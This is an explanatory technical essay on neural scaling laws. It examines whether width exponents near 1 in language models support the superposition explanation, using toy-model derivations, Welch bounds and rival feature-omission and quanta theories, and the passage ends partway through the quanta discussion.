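# Scaling-law exponents in language models as evidence for superposition

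## Scaling laws, width and the superposition claim

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's error to its size, the amount of data it trains on and the computation used to train it. For large language models, these formulas hold over several orders of magnitude, and developers use them to forecast how a bigger model will perform before training it. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the origin of this pattern as unclear. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) offer one possible explanation in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They propose that much of the error comes from superposition, in which a network represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions. Their evidence relies heavily on the rate at which error falls as networks get wider, but such a rate can have more than one cause.

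### Loss and its floor

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The next-token loss, or cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 2.30 if the probability was one tenth. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of 10.8, while a good large model has a loss of about 2.

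A quantity follows a power law in some measure of size x when it equals C/x^a, where C is a constant and a is the exponent. Its logarithm is then log C − a log x, so a plot with two logarithmic axes shows a straight line with slope −a. Doubling x halves the quantity when the exponent is 1, leaves 79% of it when the exponent is 1/3, and leaves 95% when the exponent is 0.076. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the straight line is observed over a particular range of sizes, and different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

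The loss of a language model cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she poured herself a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and even a perfect model would have to divide its probability between them. The average cost of this uncertainty is the irreducible loss, L₀. Subtracting it from the measured loss leaves the reducible loss, and it is the reducible loss that can go on following a power law:

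L = L₀ + C/x^a

Leaving out the floor badly distorts the measured slope. Suppose that L₀ is 1.8 and that the reducible loss starts at 0.4 and halves with every doubling of width. The total loss then falls from 2.2 to 2.0 and then to 1.9. On logarithmic axes, the total has a slope of 0.14 over the first doubling and 0.07 over the second, although the reducible loss has a slope of 1 throughout.

### Width, depth and parameter count

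Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector of m numbers for each token and passes it through ℓ layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. The width of the model, or model dimension, is m, and its depth is ℓ. After the last layer, a matrix called the output layer or language-model head turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

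Width m and depth ℓ (the number of layers) determine most of the parameter count N, the number of trained weights. In each layer of a standard transformer, the attention part (which moves information between tokens) has four matrices of size m by m, and the feed-forward part has two of size m by 4m. That makes 4m² + 8m² = 12m² weights per layer, so N ≈ 12m²ℓ. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this approximation, which leaves out the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. The omission hardly matters for a large model but matters a good deal for a small one. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has width 8,192 and 80 layers, for which the approximation gives 64 billion. The smallest network in the same study, with width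 512 and 8 layers, has 25 million weights by the approximation and 44 million by DeepMind's count. A vocabulary matrix of 32,000 by 512 accounts for 16 million of the difference.

The formula uses the square of the width, so the slopes in width and in parameter count differ for the same models. The table shows a hypothetical family of models whose reducible loss is exactly proportional to 1/m.

| Width m | Depth ℓ | Parameter count N | Reducible loss |
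|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.2 billion | 0.40 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.6 billion | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 12.9 billion | 0.10 |

Each step doubles both width and depth, which multiplies the parameter count N by 2² × 2 = 8 and halves the loss. The slope is 1 against width and 1/3 against N, since the cube root of 8 is 2. A width exponent (α_m) near 1 and a parameter exponent (α_N) near 1/3 can therefore describe the same networks.

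The conversion assumes that depth grows in proportion to width. If depth stayed fixed, doubling the width would multiply N by only 4, and the same 1/m loss would have a slope of 1/2 in N. Real model families roughly follow the assumption. From the smallest to the largest network that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, width rises tenfold, from 512 to 5,120, while depth rises about sixfold, from 8 to 47. Depth may also reduce the loss directly. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a later overview by Liu, who is also first author on the superposition paper, adds a term proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is depth. When width and depth double together, both terms halve, and the slope in N is again 1/3. A parameter exponent of 1/3 is therefore not enough to distinguish an effect of width from an effect of depth.

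### Fitted parameter exponents, 2020 to 2024

Most published exponents describe how loss falls with parameter count, N, partly because Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a network mattered little once N was fixed. A network with 6 layers and width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and width 1,600. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and fitted a bare power law, L = (N_c/N)^α_N, with α_N ≈ 0.076. This formula has no irreducible term, so it predicts that loss approaches zero as N grows. They knew that this must fail eventually, because the entropy of natural language is above zero, but they saw no sign that their models were nearing that limit.

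Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor in. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = L₀ + A/N^α_N + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. The A term stands for the shortfall of a perfectly trained network of limited size, and the B term for the effect of limited training. They obtained L₀ = 1.69, α_N = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The parameter exponent had grown more than fourfold in two years.

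Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, then checked the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. They found that the original optimizer had stopped before it reached the best fit, and that rounding the published values had made the fit worse. Their own fit raised the floor to 1.82 and the data exponent to 0.37. The parameter exponent barely changed, from an unrounded 0.339 to 0.348 (standard error 0.02), and the difference is not statistically significant. Both values are compatible with 1/3.

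Liu attributes the bias in early exponents to the assumption that L₀ is zero. The refitted formula allows a rough check of how much of the jump from 0.076 to 0.34 comes from that assumption. With unlimited data, it gives a loss of 2.61 at 100 million parameters and 2.17 at one billion. A power law with no floor, fitted to those two points, has an exponent of 0.08, almost exactly the 2020 value. Between 10 million and 100 million parameters, the same procedure gives 0.14, so the missing floor probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two studies also set the learning rate differently and counted different parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recounts later attempts to reconcile them, in which the exclusion of embedding parameters from the 2020 counts plays a part.

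The loss due to limited model size is also small in the models that people use. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the refitted formula gives 1.82 for the floor, 0.08 for limited size and 0.08 for limited data. The size term, which a theory of width would have to explain, is therefore about 4% of the total. It is much larger in small models (1.06 at 44 million parameters), and the slope can be measured only because of this range. But Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the figure only to within about 0.01, which is an eighth of the size term for the Chinchilla-sized model. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, also reports that differences in formula, training set-up and curve fitting may lead to significantly different conclusions. For both reasons, the second decimal place of any of these exponents may be unreliable.

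### Features and superposition

The proposed explanation starts from the idea that the internal vector represents features. A feature is an elementary property of the input, for instance that a passage is in French or that a token refers to a particular famous person. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in the space of internal vectors. The vector for a token is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by its strength, and projecting the vector onto a direction recovers that feature's strength. They admit that a feature is hard to define satisfactorily. Their working definition, which they call slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

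A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents m features or fewer, the strength of each feature can be recovered exactly. Superposition means the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap.

The simplest example is three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two is −1/2, and the squared overlap, which measures how strongly they interfere, is 1/4. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, projecting onto each of the other two directions gives −1/2 instead of 0. This error is interference, and the nonlinear ReLU function removes it completely by replacing negative numbers with zero. If two features are present, each with strength 1, each reads as 1/2 instead of 1, and the ReLU does not correct this. If all three are present with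 equal strength, their directions cancel and the vector is zero. Packing three features into two dimensions therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

Elhage and colleagues built a small network, the toy model, to see whether training would find such arrangements. The network compresses a list of feature strengths into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct it. In one experiment, they used five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially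 with the dimension, so higher-dimensional spaces have far more room for features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks.

Large language models are at least under the same sort of pressure. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and perhaps many more abstract concepts, in a space of a few thousand dimensions at most. They distinguish weak superposition, in which a network represents roughly the m most frequent features cleanly and ignores the rest, from strong superposition, in which it represents nearly all the features with overlapping directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls the cases in between partial representation, where the directions overlap but the network still ignores some features.

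### The claim and what it depends on

Liu and colleagues claim that under strong superposition, the squared overlaps between feature directions shrink in inverse proportion to the model's width, and that the loss shrinks at the same rate for a broad class of feature frequencies. They also claim that trained language models are in this regime, and that this is a central reason their loss falls with size as it does.

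In support, they report a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of openly available models, and they infer 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models from the refitted parameter exponent. They acknowledge that their toy model, unlike a language model, has no transformer layers and reconstructs its input instead of predicting the next token, and that they have not solved it rigorously. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes scaling laws among the phenomena that superposition might explain, but notes that the fits concern the language-model head, which is only one part of the network.

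How strongly the match supports superposition depends on three questions. The first is whether a slope of 1 in width follows from superposition, and for which feature frequencies. The second is what else would produce that slope. Liu and colleagues themselves cite two earlier arguments, neither of which assumes superposition, that errors average out and the loss falls as one over width, though they doubt that one of these applies to language models. The third is whether the toy model describes large trained networks in anything besides the slope, such as the way directions overlap in their output layers.

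## How overlapping features give a loss proportional to 1/width

Liu and colleagues obtain a width exponent of 1 from a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. Geometry is almost enough to establish their claim that squared overlaps shrink as 1/m. The link from overlaps to loss is less certain because it depends on how the network recovers the features, how many are active at once and how unequal their frequencies are.

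### The toy model and its controls

An input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. The number for feature i is

x_i = u_i v_i

Here u_i is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, and v_i is the strength of the feature when it is present, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. All these variables are independent. The probabilities are small, so most entries of x are zero. The sum of the probabilities, E, is the activation density, or the average number of features active in one input.

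The weights form a matrix W with n rows and m columns. Row W_i is the direction of feature i. The network computes

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

The first line forms the internal vector h, and the second projects h onto every row, adds a bias b_i (a trained constant) for each feature, and applies the ReLU. The loss is the squared difference between y and x, averaged over inputs. The loss weights all features equally, so they differ only in how often they occur.

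If only feature 1 is active, with strength v, then h is vW₁, and before the ReLU the output for feature 1 is v times the squared length of W₁, plus the bias. This equals v, the correct output, if W₁ has length 1 and the bias is zero. For any other feature j, the correct output is zero, but the network computes v(W_j·W₁) + b_j before the ReLU. This interference causes an error whenever the total is positive.

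Liu and colleagues wanted to control how many features keep a row of appreciable length, rather than leave this to training. They modified weight decay, a standard procedure that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Under ordinary weight decay, a rare feature seldom appears in the data to counteract the shrinking, so its row shrinks to almost nothing, which gives weak superposition. They also allowed the decay coefficient to be negative, which pushes the length of every row towards 1, so that even rare features keep a direction. With n much larger than m, the rows must then overlap, which gives strong superposition. This control lets them compare the two regimes on the same data, but they partly imposed the regime in which they measured the slope of 1.

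### How fast squared overlaps shrink

The squared overlap between two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/m.

Training might find something better than random directions, but not by much. For ν unit vectors in m dimensions, with ν greater than m, the mean squared overlap between different vectors cannot be lower than

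κ² = (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

This is the Welch bound, for which Shi and colleagues give a short proof. The dot products form a ν-by-ν matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to ν. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero because the vectors have only m dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, and then it is ν²/m. Subtracting the ν ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, ν(ν − 1), gives their smallest possible mean square, κ².

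Vectors that reach this minimum form a tight frame. If all their pairwise overlaps also have the same size, κ, they form an equiangular tight frame, and their largest overlap is as small as possible. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane are an example, since their squared overlap of 1/4 equals κ² for ν = 3 and m = 2. An equiangular tight frame can have at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors, which is three in a plane, so five directions in a pentagon cannot form one. They still form a tight frame, with a mean squared overlap of 0.375, but neighbouring directions overlap less than directions two places apart.

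The table applies these formulas to 50,000 vectors, about the size of a language model's vocabulary.

| Quantity | m = 1,000 | m = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared overlap, random directions | 0.00100 | 0.00025 |
| Welch bound κ² | 0.00098 | 0.00023 |
| Angle between vectors with overlap κ | 88.2° | 89.1° |
| Largest possible equiangular tight frame | 500,500 | 8,002,000 |

The mean squared overlap of random directions is within 2% of the best possible value at the smaller width and within 9% at the larger. When the width quadruples, the random value falls by a factor of 4 and the Welch bound by 4.26, which give exponents of 1 and 1.05. The second exponent is slightly above 1 because a width of 4,000 is no longer negligible next to 50,000 features. The 1/m law for overlaps therefore hardly depends on how well training arranges the vectors, provided that it spreads them over all directions.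 If training gathers them into clusters, the mean squared overlap can be far above 1/m, and the Welch bound, which is only a minimum, no longer determines how the overlap changes with width.

Trained toy networks seem to spread the vectors out. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore trained a version with 10,000 equally frequent features in which all rows had to have the same length but could point in any direction. The spread of the overlaps fell to the Welch value at the widths they tested.

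Squared overlaps shrink only as 1/m, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m. Liu and colleagues reconcile the two facts in the slides for their 2025 conference talk. Among n random vectors, the largest squared overlap is of the order of ln n / m, so n can grow exponentially with m while the overlap stays within a fixed tolerance. But the interference among a fixed number of features falls only as 1/m. The width exponent concerns a fixed number of features, since building a wider model does not add features to language.

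### Why the loss follows the overlaps

Small overlaps do not automatically produce a small loss, or one that falls as 1/m. Shi and colleagues consider n uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, stored along the directions of a tight frame and read back without a ReLU. If the readout uses the same matrix as the encoding, the total squared error is n(n − m)/m times the variance of one feature. This falls roughly as 1/m when m is much smaller than n. But outputting zero for every feature would give an error of only n times the variance, which is lower whenever m is less than half of n.

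If the readout can use a different matrix, the lowest possible error is n − m times the variance. With 50,000 features, increasing the width from 1,000 to 4,000 lowers this error by only 6%. The feature directions and their overlaps are the same for both readouts, but the error has a slope near 0 with this readout and near 1 with the other. The 1/m law for the loss must therefore depend on how the readout handles the interference.

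In the toy model, the readout filters the interference with the bias and the ReLU. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the loss should follow the squared overlaps, but they did not solve for the bias. *Emergent phases of superposition* solves for it approximately, for equally frequent features. The interference on a feature is the sum of contributions from the E active features. The mean square of each contribution is the mean squared strength, 4/3, times the mean squared overlap, 1/m. The mean squared interference is therefore 4E/(3m).

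With 10,000 features, 10 of them active, and a width of 1,000, the typical interference is the square root of 0.0133, or about 0.12, compared with an average strength of 1 for active features. Nearly 10,000 inactive features each receive interference of this size, so without filtering, their squared errors would add up to ten times the total squared strength of the active features.

A negative bias acts as a threshold. Interference below it gives an output of zero, and only the rare larger values get through. Raising the threshold removes more interference but also subtracts more from the active features. Slightly longer rows can compensate for this on average, but not for weak and strong features at once, because lengthening a row multiplies a feature's strength while the bias subtracts a constant.

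The best threshold balances these errors. It is a multiple of the typical interference, and the multiple depends on how sparse the inputs are but not on the width. (For very sparse inputs, it approaches the square root of 2 ln(n/E).) If the width quadruples, the typical interference halves and the best threshold halves too. All the errors shrink in proportion, and their squares fall by a factor of 4. This is why the nonlinear filtering greatly reduces the loss without changing its slope. When many features are active, but far fewer than m, and m is in turn far below n, the loss per feature becomes

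L ≈ (2σ²E² / (mn)) ln(n/E)

where σ² is the variance of the strengths of active features, here 1/3. In the example, the formula puts the total error at about 3.5% of the total squared strength, down from ten times that strength.

In this limit, the leading term contains the factor σ² and would vanish if all active features were equally strong, because longer rows could then compensate completely for the threshold. The network needs this threshold because the features overlap. Most of the remaining loss therefore comes from the threshold distorting active features, and less comes from interference leaking into inactive ones.

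The calculation treats the interference as normally distributed. In trained networks, the distribution has a thinner positive tail, so less interference passes the threshold and the formula somewhat overestimates the loss. The gap grows with the ratio of m to n, so a measured slope should be slightly steeper than 1 when the network's width is not much smaller than the number of features.

### Slopes measured in the toy model

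The main experiment of Liu and colleagues used 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, so the number of features per dimension ranged from 1,280 down to 10. They made feature frequency fall with rank exponentially, as a power law or linearly. Under strong superposition, the fitted width exponents for these three cases were 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05, respectively. Each fit leaves out some of the points, so its exponent describes only part of the range of widths.

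Two of the three values agree with 1. The third, 0.89, is below 1 by about twice its stated uncertainty. This difference matters over a wide range of widths, since widening the network 128-fold would reduce the loss 75-fold with an exponent of 0.89 and 128-fold with an exponent of 1. The finite number of features is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because it should make the measured slope steeper. Between widths of 512 and 1,024, the Welch bound for 10,240 vectors falls with an exponent of 1.08. The result is still notable because the exponent is nearly the same for an exponential, a power law and a straight line, which are very different curves.

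In a broader scan with 1,000 features, Liu and colleagues varied the weight decay and the frequency exponent α, in p_i ∝ 1/i^α. When the weight decay was negative enough to keep nearly all features represented, the width exponent stayed close to 1 for a range of fairly flat frequency distributions. When they varied the activation density, the loss grew in proportion to the density, but the slope against width did not change.

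*Emergent phases of superposition* qualifies that last finding. Its experiments used no weight decay, so the network was free to drop features. With 10,000 equally frequent features and 50 active on average, narrow networks split the features into two groups, even though nothing distinguished one feature from another. Rows in one group had length near 1, and rows in the other had almost no length. At widths of roughly 350 and above, all rows had about the same length. The loss fell slowly with width below this transition and approximately as 1/m above it.

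A simple comparison explains the transition. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount that does not depend on width, whereas keeping it exposes the network to interference that falls as 1/m. In a narrow network, dropping features is cheaper. For strengths between 0 and 2, the approximate theory puts the critical width at E ln(n/E), which is 265 in this example and so somewhat low. Apart from a constant factor, this is also the number of measurements that compressed sensing needs to recover a list of n numbers of which only E are nonzero. (Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that deals with reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.)

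This result makes the slope of 1 more credible in one respect, because it shows that a sufficiently wide network adopts strong superposition even without negative weight decay. But the slope can be independent of the activation density only at widths above the transition. For 10,240 features, the formula gives a critical width of about 9 if one feature is active on average, which is at the bottom of the range of widths that Liu and colleagues used. If 50 were active, the critical width would be about 266, and three quarters of that range (counted in doublings) would lie below it. Forcing the rows to equal length does not remove the problem, since networks trained under that constraint showed a similar bend in the loss.

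The loss also depends on density differently in the two studies. In the 2025 experiments it grows in proportion to E, while in the later theory it grows roughly as E² once all features have rows. The two results may describe different conditions. If an input rarely has more than one active feature, doubling E doubles how often interference can arise, so the loss should grow linearly. The later formula assumes that many features are active together, so doubling E doubles both the number of active features and the mean squared interference on each. Neither rule affects the exponent in m, but the difference would matter for predicting the size of the loss.

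*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), which mainly concerns how loss falls during training, found a steeper slope in another toy network. As the bottleneck width increased from 32 to 512, the final loss fell with an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01. The paper describes this as a roughly inverse relationship, in close agreement with Liu and colleagues. That description is generous, because an exponent of 1.30 reduces the loss 37-fold over this 16-fold range, while an inverse relationship would reduce it 16-fold. Part of the excess may arise because the bottleneck is not much smaller than the number of features, which would steepen the slope as it does in the Welch bound. The fitting error of 0.01 also excludes the variation between superposition models, which is much larger, so an exponent of 0.9 or 1.1 in a language model would not by itself count against superposition.

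### Skewed frequencies

The width exponent differs from 1 when a few features are much more frequent than the rest. In the simulations with p_i ∝ 1/i^α, it rises towards 2(α − 1) as α becomes large. This expression equals 1 at α = 1.5 and 2 at α = 2.

An extreme case in the slides by Liu and colleagues shows why the 1/m argument must fail at some point. Suppose that only the first feature ever occurs. The network can give it one direction and point all the other rows the opposite way. When the first feature is active, every other output is negative before the ReLU, which sets it to zero. The loss is then zero with only two dimensions, even though the overlaps are as large as they can be. The loss depends on interference between features that occur, weighted by how often they do. An unweighted average over all pairs represents this well only if the network treats the features more or less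 alike.

For less extreme cases, Liu and colleagues offer a conjecture based on the size limit of equiangular tight frames. At most m(m + 1)/2 vectors, or about m²/2, can have equal and minimal overlaps. A network trained on skewed data might give such an arrangement to the most frequent features, which then contribute little error. The loss would come from the features that do not fit, so it would be proportional to their total frequency:

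L ∝ Σ p_i, summed over all i > m²/2

For a power law with α above 1, the sum of 1/i^α beyond some rank r is proportional to r^(1−α). Substituting m²/2 for r, where m is the width, makes the sum proportional to m^(−2(α−1)). With α = 2, a network of width 100 has room for about 5,000 features and one of width 200 for about 20,000. The total frequency of the remaining features falls by a factor of 4 when the width doubles, which is a slope of 2.

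Liu and colleagues found that the directions of the more frequent features have small and nearly equal overlaps with one another, which is some evidence for the picture behind the conjecture. But they could not solve the model, and the formula is a guess that fits the simulations. The conjecture also has a gap. If interference among the fitted features and the neglect of the others were two errors that simply add up, the one that falls more slowly would dominate in wide networks. At α = 1.2 the conjectured term falls with an exponent of only 0.4, so the total should too, rather than with an exponent of 1. The loss can fall with the larger exponent only if the two formulas describe alternative arrangements of the vectors and training finds whichever has the lower loss. This is plausible but unproven.

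The number of features in the simulations also limits the test. With 1,000 features, m²/2 exceeds the number of features once the width passes 45, so the sum in the conjecture has no terms. With 10,240 features, this happens once the width passes 143. The formula can therefore apply only to the narrower networks in these experiments, whereas the claim about language models concerns widths of hundreds or thousands.

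The simulations suggest that the slope is still 1 at α near 1, which matters for language because Shi and colleagues note that token frequencies have roughly this exponent. No calculation yet covers that case. The theory in *Emergent phases of superposition* treats unequal frequencies only as a small correction to equal ones. Even at α = 0.2, where the most frequent of 10,000 features is about five times as frequent as the average, it explains why frequent features take up more of the m dimensions and why the loss goes down, but not the size of either effect. Its leading formula does not depend on α, although the measured loss does.

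Correlation between features raises a similar difficulty. In the toy model, features occur independently, but in language they clearly do not. Shi and colleagues explain that two features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little interference, while features that often occur together may help to reconstruct each other if their directions are aligned. A network trained on correlated features could thus have large overlaps that do no harm. The mean squared overlap would then overstate the interference, and its slope might differ from that of the loss.

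### From squared error to cross-entropy

Language models minimise cross-entropy, and their output layer has no ReLU. A token's score is the dot product of its row in that layer with the last internal vector h. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Liu and colleagues use an expansion for small overlaps to argue that the 1/m law still holds with this loss and output layer.

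They assume that h points along the row of the right token and that the lengths of the rows do not depend on the width of the model. Let a be the score of the right token, and let c_j be the cosine between its row and the row of a wrong token j. If all rows have the same length, the score of token j is a·c_j, and the loss is

L = ln(1 + e^(−a) Σ e^(a·c_j))

where the sum runs over the wrong tokens. For small overlaps, e^(a·c) is approximately 1 + ac + a²c²/2. If the cosines average zero, the middle term cancels in the sum. The average of c² is 1/m. For a vocabulary of V tokens, this gives

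L ≈ ln(1 + K) + (K / (1 + K)) · a²/(2m), with K = (V − 1)e^(−a)

The first term is the loss that would remain if all the rows were perpendicular, and it does not change with width as long as a is fixed. In a fit, it would be included in the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss caused by overlap, which is proportional to 1/m. For 50,000 tokens and a score of 15, the first term is 0.015, and the second is 0.0017 at width 1,000 and 0.0004 at width 4,000.

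The expansion needs the product of score and cosine, a·c, to be small, so a small cosine may not be enough when the score is 15. The width has to be much larger than a²/2, which is about 112 in this example. At width 1,000, the expansion gives an average e^(a·c) of 1.11, and the exact value for random directions is 1.12. At width 100, it gives 2.1, but the exact value is about 3. In very narrow models, the loss from overlap would therefore be higher than the 1/m formula predicts, and would at first fall faster than 1/m as width increases.

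The assumption that row lengths stay fixed matters more. The score a depends on the lengths of the right token's row and of h, and K falls exponentially as a rises. Suppose each doubling of width raised a by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which is less than 5% of a score of 15. K would halve, and since K is small, the first term would halve too. The loss would then fall approximately as 1/m even with no contribution from the overlaps, and the overlap term itself would fall nearly as 1/m². A slow drift in the lengths could therefore produce the predicted slope without overlap, or distort it. Researchers should check that the lengths stay fixed in trained models before reading the width exponent as a sign of overlap.

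The least realistic assumption is that h aligns with the right token. When two continuations are both reasonable, such as "tea" and "coffee", h has to lie somewhere between their rows. A model may also be wrong about what comes next because its layers failed to extract something from the earlier text. The expansion leaves out this error, which may depend on width and depth in its own way. The problem cannot arise in the toy model, because the correct output is the input itself. *Emergent phases of superposition*, which two of the same people wrote a year after the original argument, still lists other architectures and loss functions among the cases that remain to be verified.

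## Slopes from features the model leaves out

A loss can fall as one over width without any interference between features. Suppose a network represents the most important features perfectly and ignores the rest. Its loss comes entirely from the ignored features, so it falls as the network gets wider and ignores fewer of them. If feature importance falls as a power law with rank, the loss also follows a power law. Several theories of scaling use this reasoning but make different assumptions about what the network learns (features, skills or regions of a data space) and whether its width or its parameter count limits how much it can learn. Each gives a width exponent of 1 when the data has a particular property, so its strength as an alternative to superposition depends on whether text has that property.

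### Weak superposition

The toy model itself behaves this way under weak superposition, which Liu and colleagues produced with positive weight decay. In the ideal case, the m most frequent features have perpendicular directions and every other feature has a row of zeros. The network reconstructs the first m features exactly. For an ignored feature i, the output depends only on the bias, and the best constant output is the feature's average value. The squared error is then the variance of x_i. Since the feature is present with probability p_i, and its strength has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 4/3, the variance is (4/3)p_i − p_i². The second term is negligible for rare features, so

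L ≈ (4/3) Σ p_i, summed over all i > m

Let frequency fall with rank as p_i ∝ 1/i^α, with α above 1 and far more features than dimensions. Replacing the sum with an integral from m upwards gives m^(1−α)/(α − 1), and therefore

L ∝ m^(−(α−1))

With α = 2, the sum of 1/i² beyond rank m is almost exactly 1/m, so the width exponent is 1. The represented directions are perpendicular, so their squared overlaps are zero, and the slope comes only from the frequencies of the features that the network leaves out.

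Liu and colleagues checked this with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. With positive weight decay, the measured losses closely followed the summed frequency of the ignored features. In the networks closest to the ideal case, the width exponent was close to α − 1. At α = 2, the width exponent is 1 under weak superposition and about 2 under strong superposition, while at α = 1.5 it is 0.5 and about 1. A measured slope can therefore distinguish the regimes only if the frequency exponent α is also known.

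### Frequencies that fall as one over rank

Token frequencies in text have an exponent α near 1, and at α = 1 the formula α − 1 gives a slope of zero. The sum over an endless list of features would then be infinite, but a vocabulary is finite. For n tokens with p_i ∝ 1/i, the summed frequency beyond rank m is roughly proportional to ln(n/m). With 50,000 tokens, this logarithm is 3.91 at width 1,000 and 3.22 at width 2,000. Doubling the width therefore reduces the sum by a factor of 1.22, which corresponds to a local slope of only 0.28. The table extends the calculation and compares it with α = 2.

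| Width m | Ignored share of occurrences, α = 1 | Slope to next width, α = 1 | Ignored share of occurrences, α = 2 | Slope to next width, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.3% | 0.28 | 0.060% | 1.03 |
| 2,000 | 28.2% | 0.35 | 0.029% | 1.06 |
| 4,000 | 22.2% | 0.46 | 0.014% | 1.13 |
| 8,000 | 16.1% | 0.69 | 0.006% | 1.31 |

The slopes rise with width because the number of tokens the network leaves out approaches zero. For α = 1, the local slope reaches 1 only at a width of about 18,400, which is the vocabulary size divided by e.

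With α = 1, each doubling of width removes the same amount of loss, about 6.1 percentage points of all occurrences in the table. When the reducible loss is proportional to 1/m, each doubling removes half as much as the one before. This difference remains when there is irreducible loss, because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change how much each doubling removes. If researchers fitted a power law with a free constant term to the α = 1 case, the fitted exponent would tend towards zero.

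If tokens are the features, weak superposition cannot explain a width exponent near 1. But Liu and colleagues call it naive to treat tokens as the features. A language model presumably also represents grammatical patterns, topics and facts, and their frequencies could fall much faster than those of tokens. If these features had a frequency exponent near 2, weak superposition would give the right slope. The token calculation rules out one version of the rival explanation, probably the easiest one to test.

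### Quanta of knowledge and skill

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the same sum but replace tokens with quanta, which are indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or a procedure for continuing a sequence of numbers. They suppose that prediction depends on many quanta, and that a network learns each one either fully or not at all, starting with the most frequently used. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the samples that use it, a network that has learned n quanta has a reducible loss proportional to the total frequency of those it hasn't learned. When frequency falls as 1/k^α with rank k, this total again scales as n^(−(α−1)).

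The difference lies in what limits n. Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so n is proportional to parameter count N, and the parameter exponent is α_N = α − 1. When depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as m³ and the width exponent is 3(α − 1). A width slope of 1 then requires α = 4/3 instead of 2. (If N grows as m^2.52, as Liu and colleagues infer for the Chinchilla models, it requires 1.40.)

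Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show that the mechanism can work. It had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies fell as a power law with an exponent of 1.4. Each input named a subtask and contained 100 random bits. The network had to report whether the sum of three of those bits was odd or even, and each subtask used a different set of three. Small networks learned the common subtasks and failed on the rare ones. Performance on each subtask improved abruptly at some network size, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. These networks had a single hidden layer, so their parameter count grew in proportion to width. The experiment therefore supports the link between frequencies and loss, but not the conversion from parameter count to width in a transformer.

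For language, they tried to find the quanta in Pythia, a family of openly available models from EleutherAI. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and computed the gradient of the loss for each one, which shows how training would change the parameters. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that such predictions use the same part of the network. Many groups were coherent, including one that contained the next numbers in numerical sequences. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, group size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.24.

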